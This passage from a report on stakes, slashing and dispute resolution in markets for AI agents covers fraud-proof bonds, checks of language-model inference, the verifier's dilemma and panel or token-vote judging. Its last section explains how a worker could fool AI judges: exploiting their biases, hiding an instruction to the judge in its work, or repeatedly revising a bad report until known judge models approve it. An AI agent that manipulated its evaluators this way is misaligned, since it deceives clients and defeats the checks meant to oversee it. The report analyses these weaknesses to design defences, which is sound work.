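*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) proposes a system that makes false claims compete with one another as well as with the honest one. It puts claims into groups of four, so the honest defender never faces more than three opponents at once. A claim drops out after failing to win its group 21 times, which allows for losses caused by an attacker blocking the defender's messages. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of false claims, so doubling the number of false claims adds little to the cost of defence.

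Nehab and colleagues compare the systems under an attack that costs 3 million ETH:

| System | Defender's bond (ETH) | Defender's expenses (ETH) | Attacker's cost per 1 ETH of defence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 6.4 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 ETH | 1 week |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 300,000 ETH | 5 weeks |

The defender gets its bond and expenses back after winning, but has to fund them until then. A competitor of BoLD calculated these figures rather than taking them from recorded attacks, but its ratio for the three-level system is almost the same as Arbitrum's own.

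Defence can be expensive even when the bond is low. The system used by Optimism, another rollup, has a bond of only 0.08 ETH, but *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, the Dave team's summary of their work, estimates that defending against a million-ETH attack on it would cost a million ETH.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, replies to the comparison on behalf of BoLD, which he helped design. He argues that the one-level version is the fair one to compare with Dave, because both rely on the same advanced cryptographic proofs. His analysis also shows how to choose the bond. An attacker with a budget of T can file T/B false claims if each requires a bond of B. If refuting a claim costs P, the honest side needs at most

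C = (T/B) × P + B

A low bond allows too many false claims, while a high one is expensive for the defender. The defender's cost C is lowest when the bond B equals √(TP), where T is the attacker's budget and P is the cost of refuting one claim. At that bond, C = 2√(TP). If T is 3 million ETH and P is 1.3 ETH, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH and the defender needs about 4,000 ETH. With a bond of 3 ETH, the defender would need 1.3 million ETH.

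Shoup also criticises Dave's low bond, because an attacker who expects to lose can still delay every withdrawal by 1.75 days for 3 ETH. Nehab and colleagues mention spite, extortion and damaging a rival's reputation as possible motives. Shoup estimates that the delay would cost Arbitrum's users about 200 ETH in a worst case where everybody wanted to withdraw at once, but only 1.4 ETH with average withdrawals. Delaying a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH would cost its owner about 24 ETH. A 3 ETH bond may therefore be enough on an ordinary day, but too low when an attacker can choose when to attack.

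An honest party can also use its winnings from earlier disputes to fund later ones. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a system that resolves disputes in rounds and pays the winner before the next round starts. If the number of disputes doubles each round, ten rounds are enough for 1,023 opponents, and the honest party's own bonds stay constant. But this requires quick and correct verdicts, since a wrong verdict early on would take away the money for the next round.

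These attackers lose their bonds because a computer can prove their claims false. If the dispute is about the quality of a report, some false claims will succeed, and the attacker can use the winnings to pay for more of them. The ratios for BoLD and Dave therefore don't apply to such disputes.

### What the remedies cost

The usual protection against false accusations is to make the accuser post a bond too. If a false accusation succeeds with probability q and brings the accuser R, it doesn't pay when the accuser's bond B satisfies

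B ≥ qR / (1 − q)

If a false accuser has a 10% chance of winning a $2,000 stake, the bond has to be at least $222. If the accuser is a rival that would also gain $5,000 of business by winning, the bond has to be at least $778. But clients with honest complaints have to post the same bond, and some won't be able to afford it. If this lets a fifth of the cheats who would have been caught escape, p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the minimum stake for workers rises from $2,000 to $2,500.

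Shoup describes a bond that rises with each claim, so that the tenth claim costs ten times as much as the first. A single honest complaint stays cheap, while an attacker pays much more to file many. However, an honest party that files late pays the highest price. In an agent market, somebody would also have to distinguish a hundred false complaints from those of a hundred clients whom the same agent has cheated.

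Paying the accuser less also helps. A market could limit compensation to the client's proven loss and send the rest of the slashed stake to an insurance pool. Accusers would then make much less money by tricking an agent into a fault or filing a false complaint. But clients would also have less reason to investigate and report misconduct, and this wouldn't deter a rival that only wants to hurt the agent.

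A cap on stakes keeps honest operators in the market but weakens deterrence. In the example with a 2% error rate, a cap of $952 would deter gains of up to about $476, so clients would need other protection on jobs where an agent could steal $1,000. A cap may also be needed to keep the adjudicator secure. *Accord* (2026), a design for arbitration by paid jurors on the Solana blockchain, warns that a dispute must be worth less than the cost of capturing the jury, either by bribery or by acquiring most of its stake. If capturing a jury costs $1,500, a $2,000 stake gives somebody a reason to do it.

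Paying interest on locked stakes would reduce k. Arbitrum favours paying people who post bonds on its results about what Ethereum's validators earn, which is 3% to 4% a year. But somebody has to fund these payments, and the payments don't compensate for wrong verdicts. In the example with a 2% error rate, eliminating the cost of locking money would raise the ceiling only from $952 to $1,000.

Graduated penalties can help if they increase with the strength of the evidence. Suppose adjudicators convict 50% of cheats, 40% on clear evidence and 10% on doubtful evidence. They also convict honest workers in 2% of jobs, 0.2% on clear evidence and 1.8% on doubtful evidence. If workers lose the whole stake when the evidence is clear and a tenth of it when the evidence is doubtful, the minimum stake rises to about $2,440 and the ceiling to about $4,170, so a market that had no workable stake now has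 a range of them. However, cheats who leave only doubtful evidence lose very little.

Always taking only part of the stake doesn't have this benefit. At the 0.5% error rate, halving λ doubles the minimum to $4,000 but raises the ceiling only to $5,714, because operators have to lock up more money to face the same penalty. Light penalties for first offences have a different weakness, because an operator that can change its name can always appear to be a first offender.

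Appeals can correct wrong verdicts, but they take time and money. *An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative (Full Version)* (2022) explains that in Kleros, a blockchain-based court, each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one. If a case starts with three jurors at $5 each, the first appeal costs $35, the second $75 and the third $155. A worker that earns $20 per job may have to accept a wrong verdict because it can't pay for the next appeal, while a richer opponent can keep appealing.

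A single appeal could still be worthwhile. Suppose it costs the worker $35 and corrects three-quarters of wrongful slashings. If only wrongly convicted workers appealed, appeals would cost an honest worker about 70 cents per job on average and reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, raising the ceiling from $952 to about $3,200. But guilty workers can appeal too. If a tenth of them succeed, p falls to 0.45 and the minimum stake rises to $2,222. Disputed stakes also stay locked longer. In *Accord*'s worked example, the parties have 72 hours to appeal before the verdict becomes final.

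## How is misbehaviour detected, and who decides?

A stake deters misconduct only if somebody can show that a rule was broken. The kind of fault mostly determines how often this can be shown and how often an honest operator loses its stake by mistake.

Some faults can be proved from messages the agent has signed. Suppose an agent sells exclusive use of a dataset to two different clients and signs both contracts with its key. Anyone who holds both contracts can send them to a smart contract, which checks the signatures and slashes the agent's stake. Proof-of-stake blockchains use the same method to punish validators that sign two conflicting blocks. Such verdicts are almost never wrong, unless a thief had the key or the operator accidentally ran two copies of the agent. But someone has to obtain both contracts, and the two clients may never show each other theirs.

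Repeating the work reveals other faults. If the worker in the broker's example made up its numbers, rerunning the pricing model will show it.

Faults of judgement are much harder to establish. A market report may overlook an important lawsuit, or an agent may send a customer file to a supplier that didn't need it. Whether that was careless depends on what the client asked for, what the agent could have known and what a careful agent would have done. Most of the work people want from language-model agents, such as research, negotiation and managing accounts, can go wrong this way. It can also be unclear who was at fault. One agent may leave a warning out of a summary, a second may rely on the summary, and a third may pay a fraudulent invoice as a result. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands" and warn that it makes accountability hard to trace in large groups of agents.

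A single job can involve all three kinds of fault, so technical checks may settle only part of a dispute. For example, proof that the promised model wrote a report shows that the operator didn't substitute a cheaper one, but it doesn't show that the report is good.

### Repeating the work

Repeating a language model's work is not a conclusive check, because two honest runs can give different answers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on the type of graphics processor (GPU), its software and how many other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the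 model's random choices turned off, produced 80 different answers. A contract that slashed every worker whose text differed from the checker's would punish many honest workers.

Special software can make the results identical by fixing the order of the calculations, and Allen and colleagues describe a version that works across different types of hardware. But every worker and checker would have to use it, and many providers run their own software. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how large the differences are. Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the fact that a language model's random choices come from a number called a seed. With the same seed, honest runs agree on more than 98% of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The checker takes these steps:

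1. It feeds the worker's finished text into its own copy of the model. Reading a text this way is often three to five times as fast as writing it.
2. For each token, it calculates a score z for every possible choice, including the random element from the seed.
3. It compares the worker's token t with the checker's own preferred token t′ by calculating z(t′) − z(t). The result is zero if they are the same, and grows as the worker's choice becomes harder to explain by rounding.
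4. It averages the differences over many tokens and flags the worker if the average is above a threshold.

Token-DiFR was tested on three open models, with about a million tokens for each set-up, and judged at thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. To save money, a provider might store the model's weights with four bits per number instead of 16. Token-DiFR could tell these runs from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, in which the provider compresses only the model's working memory of the text.

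Detection became harder when the checker and the worker used different GPUs. For one of the three models, the standard score then couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of word choice, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large differences could. Honest runs on one software package differed from the reference about as much as the compressed-memory runs did, so the researchers left them out of their main pool of honest runs. In a market with slashing, a worker that used this package could lose its stake without cheating.

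The contract has to define what counts as cheating. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing model providers, treats running a model at eight bits instead of 16 as an attack. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a checker could set its tolerance by measuring the effect of compressing the working memory to eight bits. A worker that reduces precision to eight bits might comply with one market's rules and break another's.

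Even a 1% error rate is high if each alarm leads to a slashing, because a provider checked once a week has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating the check on new text would remove most alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by an unusual GPU, since the same difference would appear again. A market would do better to respond to the first alarm with a second check on matching hardware.

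Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster method, in which the worker sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. The method detected four-bit weights from just two tokens. But it shows only that the right model processed the text, which a cheaper model may have written. To cheat this way, the operator would still have to run the right model over the finished text, which takes away much of the saving.

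### Proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic proof lets the checker avoid repeating the work. The worker produces a file, which anyone can check quickly, showing that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output. With a zero-knowledge proof, the worker can also keep the model's weights secret. The chance of accepting a false proof can be made negligible, but the assurance covers only a precisely specified computation, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out.

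The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are far faster. *Sable* (2026) reports a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model with an input of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds on one GPU. The first proof on a new machine takes about 24 minutes longer because the software has to compile. Sable doesn't yet have a zero-knowledge mode, so it isn't ready for operators that need to keep their models secret.

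In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers FlashProve the most efficient earlier system, but reports that it takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof on one GPU as an ordinary eight-GPU server takes to read the prompt. Its proofs also cover only a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. The real model can give a different answer on long texts, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof.

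Song's own design lets the provider run its usual software and then proves a random sample of the calculations. The provider doesn't know in advance which ones it will have to prove. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k random samples include at least one bad piece with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

At the default setting, the guarantee applies only if at least half the computation is bad, so a provider that skips slightly less than half can pass every time. Lowering this threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. The default may be adequate against an operator that swaps the whole model, since all the work is then bad, but it is a weak defence against one that alters a few important words.

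Song tested the tolerances on about 1.85 million blocks of honest calculations with no false rejections. However, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the secrecy argument for the fastest version is unfinished. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. The proof does not cover whether information from outside tools is true, so an agent that relies on a false web page can still produce a valid proof.

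Secure hardware is a less resource-intensive option. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement about what it ran. The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody has found a way to extract the chip's secrets. Allen and colleagues call the approach highly efficient, while Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) say in *TAO* that limited storage and computing capacity can slow it down.

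Allen and colleagues also describe statistical proofs that add only milliseconds. The provider commits to a record of all the model's internal values, and the checker follows a random path through the record from the output back to the input. The method can detect when a provider used a different model, but researchers have not yet shown that it can detect a provider that invents the whole record.

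### Accepting results unless someone objects

Checking results with proofs requires a proof for every job, even when nobody doubts the result. AgentChain avoids this by accepting results unless someone challenges them, but its method of settling disputes requires honest runs of the same job to match exactly. Yao and colleagues adapt the method to neural networks, whose honest runs differ slightly.

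Before any work starts, the model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its weights and of the sequence of mathematical operations it performs. The owner also measures how much each operation's result normally varies between GPUs. A worker runs the model and posts the result. A challenger who reruns it and finds too large a difference can start a dispute. The two sides then narrow the disagreement to a single operation. The challenger can ask for a check against the largest error that rounding could cause, or for a committee to repeat the operation and compare the difference with the normal variation.

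In tests on a language model with eight billion parameters, the settings this system needs slowed ordinary work by 0.3%. Across four models, the challenger in a dispute had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run. The system raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The researchers also tried to change the models' answers by making many tiny alterations that stayed within the limits. None of these attacks succeeded against the limits based on normal variation, but up to 2.4% succeeded on the language model against the looser limits based on the largest possible rounding error. The safer test is therefore the one that needs a committee, so a dispute about arithmetic may be decided by vote. Yao and colleagues assume that most of the committee's members are honest.

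The system requires challengers to have access to the model, which rules out most commercial models unless the provider gives access to selected checkers. A new type of GPU can also produce differences outside the published limits, so somebody has to keep measuring the differences and updating the limits.

### Why checkers stop checking

All these methods, except requiring a proof for every job, depend on somebody deciding to check. If nearly all workers are honest, checking earns almost nothing, so checkers stop and cheating becomes safe. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma, and *It Takes Two* (2024) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues.

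In the broker's example, the worker stakes $200 and can gain $100 by inventing its results. Running the model on all 10,000 claims costs $100, so rerunning 500 randomly chosen claims costs $5 and would almost certainly expose a completely fake result. Suppose a successful challenger gets the whole $200. If one job in a hundred is fake, a watcher spends $5 per check and earns $2 on average. Checking pays only when more than 2.5% of jobs are fake. If the watcher had to rerun all the claims, checking would pay only when more than half of the jobs were fake.

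The market can settle at a point where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. If a check costs c and a successful one earns R, the share of fake jobs is

f = c / R

which is 2.5% here. The share of jobs that watchers check is G/S, or one half, because cheating then costs a worker as much on average as it earns. Raising the stake to $2,000 lowers the share of fake jobs to 0.25% and the share of checked jobs to 5%. No finite reward lowers either to zero.

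*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If verifiers report only "success" or "fail", no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the worker always works honestly and the verifiers always check honestly. If the worker were certain to be honest, a verifier could save effort by skipping the check and reporting "success".

Clients have a stronger reason to check work than hired verifiers do, because bad work harms them. If a fake pricing model would cost the broker $10,000, and the broker would receive the $200 bond for catching it, a $5 check is worth buying when more than about one job in 2,000 is fake. This helps only when clients can check the work themselves.

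One remedy is to plant errors. The market occasionally gives verifiers a result that it knows to be wrong, and penalises those who approve it. If 2% of results are planted and a check costs $5, the penalty for missing one has to be at least

$5 / 0.02 = $250

The verifiers then have a reason to check even if no real worker ever cheats. *It Takes Two* describes earlier work that uses such "attention challenges". These challenges work only if verifiers can't tell planted errors from real results. Random nonsense would be too easy to spot, and a convincing fake may take effort to make. The people who plant the errors could also run their own verifiers under other names. Verifiers also need a stake to cover the $250, which puts poorer ones at the same disadvantage.

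*It Takes Two* proposes peer prediction, which pays verifiers according to how their reports relate to one another's. Verifiers could all report "success" and agree perfectly, so the payments have to make that unprofitable. Fake identities are another problem. An operator with ten verifier identities can do one $5 check and submit ten identical reports. At $6 per report, it earns $60 for what looks like ten independent checks.

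Another remedy is to choose jobs at random and pay for the checks out of fees. If the market fully reruns 5% of jobs at $100 each, this adds $5 to the average $120 job, and deterring a $100 gain takes a $2,000 stake. If it instead does a $5 spot check on half the jobs, this adds $2.50 per job, and the stake can be $200. Cheaper checks can thus reduce both fees and stakes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers run by strangers, reports that its validators could check work up to 100 times as fast as those computers produced it. The validators could save more by checking only a random sample.

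*Proof of Sampling* (2024) similarly claims that its random checks add negligible computing. That is plausible if few jobs are checked or each check takes very little computing. But if each check is a full rerun, limiting the added computing to 1% means checking one job in a hundred, and the stake then has to be a hundred times the gain from cheating.

Spot checks also work better against operators that want to save money than against those that want to change particular results. A check of 500 prices will almost certainly catch a worker that invents 100 of the 10,000, which saves it only $1. If a rival bribes the worker to alter ten prices, the same check has a 40% chance of finding at least one. If those ten changes are worth $10,000 to the worker, deterring it would require a stake of about $25,000.

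Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits that users pay for. In their scheme, deterring cheap substitutes requires a penalty greater than the gain from cheating divided by p − ε, the same correction for false slashing as earlier. If cheating saves $80, p is 5% and ε is zero, the penalty has to exceed $1,600. An ε of 0.3% raises that minimum to about $1,702.

The formula takes the rate of voluntary challenges as given. Yao and colleagues set the reward high enough to make a challenge profitable when the worker is guilty, but a challenger has to spend money before knowing whether the worker is guilty. If cheating becomes rare, voluntary challenges may stop, leaving the paid audits to provide all of p.

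The auditors' pay can also encourage wrong verdicts. In the paper's formulas, each auditor on the committee gets a fixed fee if the committee finds the worker innocent and a share of the slashed stake if it finds the worker guilty. Suppose five auditors share half of a $2,000 penalty. Each gets $200 for a conviction, and perhaps $10 for an acquittal. Auditors who can coordinate therefore have a reason to convict honest workers. If the conviction bonus were small, they could instead acquit everyone without checking the work. The assumption of an honest majority rules out both, but the payments give auditors little incentive to be honest.

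A better approach is to ask auditors for more than "success" or "fail". An auditor of the pricing model could submit its own prices for 500 claims before it sees the worker's. Matching prices would show that somebody had done the calculation, because the auditor couldn't have guessed them. The general result about the verifier's dilemma doesn't apply to reports like these. But the worker could still send its prices to an auditor that it secretly controls. There is also no such test for a verdict on whether a market report was careless.

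### A single evaluator

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard for paying agents, proposes the simplest arrangement for settling disputes over the quality of work. The client names an evaluator when it creates the job, then puts the payment in escrow. Once the worker has submitted its work, only the evaluator can approve it, which releases the payment, or reject it, which returns the money to the client.

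The evaluator may be a smart contract, for instance one that checks a cryptographic proof. This suits work with a right answer. The evaluator may also be the client. A dishonest client can then take a $120 result, reject it and get its money back, leaving the worker with $100 in computing costs. Workers can refuse jobs that the client evaluates, but a newcomer without a reputation may have little choice.

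An independent evaluator removes this conflict but not all the risk. If the evaluator does nothing until the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client. A client that wants free work can therefore pay the evaluator to stay silent. The standard also allows a platform to take a fee from completed jobs but not from refunds. A platform that pays its evaluators from this fee gives them a reason to approve bad work.

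The core of ERC-8183 uses escrow and has no separate stake to slash, though add-on programs can supply one. In the Ethereum Magicians thread *ERC-8183*, AgentBond's developer complains that a worker has no remedy against a wrongful rejection, and proposes adding AgentBond's bonds and review panel. A participant in the same thread suggests choosing the evaluator semi-randomly, with better odds for those who stake more. A minimum stake and a waiting period would make disposable evaluators expensive, and a consistently bad evaluator would lose its stake.

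The client then couldn't simply pick a friend, but somebody would have to decide which evaluators were bad. If another panel does this, its members may need stakes and judges of their own. The chain of judges has to end with a decision that nobody checks.

### Panels and token votes

A panel is harder to bribe than a single judge, but the market has to choose its members. Suppose 100 honest people have registered as jurors with a $50 deposit each, and the market draws panels at random, giving every identity an equal chance. An operator that registers 50 identities for $2,500 controls a third of the pool and gets a majority on about 26% of three-member panels and 9% of 15-member panels. If it instead registers 150 identities for $7,500, it controls 60% of the pool and gets a majority on about 65% of three-member panels and 79% of 15-member panels. Larger panels therefore help only while the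 attacker controls less than half of the pool.

If jurors are drawn in proportion to their stake, an operator gains nothing by splitting its stake among extra names. If the honest jurors have staked a total of $1 million, an operator needs to stake $500,000 to control a third of the draws. This protects much better against a poor attacker, but a rich company may be able to afford the stake. It could then help decide cases about its own agents unless somebody knows which jurors it owns. A juror with a stake of $100 would hardly ever be chosen, even if it understood the subject well.

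*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking language-model work, randomly selects a panel of verifiers and slashes those that disagree with the others. Its analysis assumes that each verifier is honest with some probability, independently of the rest. An operator that holds several seats breaks this assumption, because its verifiers cheat together.

Penalties for disagreement can also discourage honest votes. Suppose a juror gets $5 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it. The juror believes that a worker is innocent but sees a 60% chance that the others will convict. An honest vote loses $4 on average, while a vote to convict loses $1. These penalties work well when the truth is obvious and jurors expect one another to report it, but badly when a case is difficult or one large voter has revealed how it will vote.

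A token vote extends the stake-weighted panel to everyone who holds the token. UMA, a system that settles questions for blockchain applications, accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it. If someone does, UMA can put the question to its token holders. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, uses UMA to decide who has won.

In March 2025, UMA's voters decided a Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. About $7 million had been traded. The result was "yes", although Ukraine and the United States had not signed a deal. Press reports at the time said one holder had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds.

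Critics accused the large holder of manipulating the result. A quarter of the votes isn't enough to win, so other voters must have agreed, been persuaded or followed what they expected to be the majority. Because each token carried one vote, the holder's influence came from owning so many tokens, and splitting them across three accounts added no votes. A market for agents that used such a vote could face the same problem whenever a large token holder had an interest in a verdict.

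Human reviewers who know the subject and have no stake in the outcome may be the best judges, but they are expensive. Half an hour of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $30, more than the worker earns on the broker's job. Ruan and Zhang let human panels make the final decision, with automatic freezes and falling reputation scores if the panel doesn't act. That makes sense for large missions, but a market would need a cheaper judge for small jobs.

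### AI judges

A language model acting as judge can read a client's request and the finished work in seconds, for a few cents. Studies generally find that capable models agree with human raters fairly often on ordinary questions, but that irrelevant features can sway their verdicts, such as the order of two answers, their length or a confident tone. A worker can exploit these biases, or hide an instruction to the judge in the work itself. Agreement on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform when somebody with money at stake is trying to fool it.

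Developers are already testing panels of AI judges. In a trial described in the thread *ERC-8183*, three models from different companies reviewed a piece of work. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the required threshold, so the system rejected the job. The post doesn't say whether the work was good.

If the score is the share of models that approve, a threshold above two-thirds means all three must approve. Suppose each model judges both good and bad work correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

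| Rule | Good work rejected | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three models to approve the work may be reasonable if the worker can revise it after a rejection. But if every rejection led to a slashing, an honest worker with a $200 bond would lose an average of $54 per job, far more than its $20 profit. One solution is to use a strict rule for releasing the payment and a separate one for taking the stake, such as slashing only when all three models find a serious fault and a human confirms it.

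The calculation is also too optimistic, because models learn from similar texts and their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If all three models accept the same misleading argument in 5% of bad jobs, requiring unanimity lets through about 5% of them instead of 0.1%. Adding a fourth model with the same weakness wouldn't catch these jobs.

A cheating worker that knows which models will judge its work may also be able to run them itself and revise a bad report until they approve it. If each new version has a 2.8% chance of passing a two-of-three vote, the worker has about an even chance of finding one that passes within 25 versions, for a few dollars in model fees. It then submits only that version. The market could choose the judges at random after the worker has submitted, or have people review a random sample of the approved reports. Choosing judges at random helps only if tricks that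 work on one set of models don't work on the next, and human review brings back the cost of reviewers.
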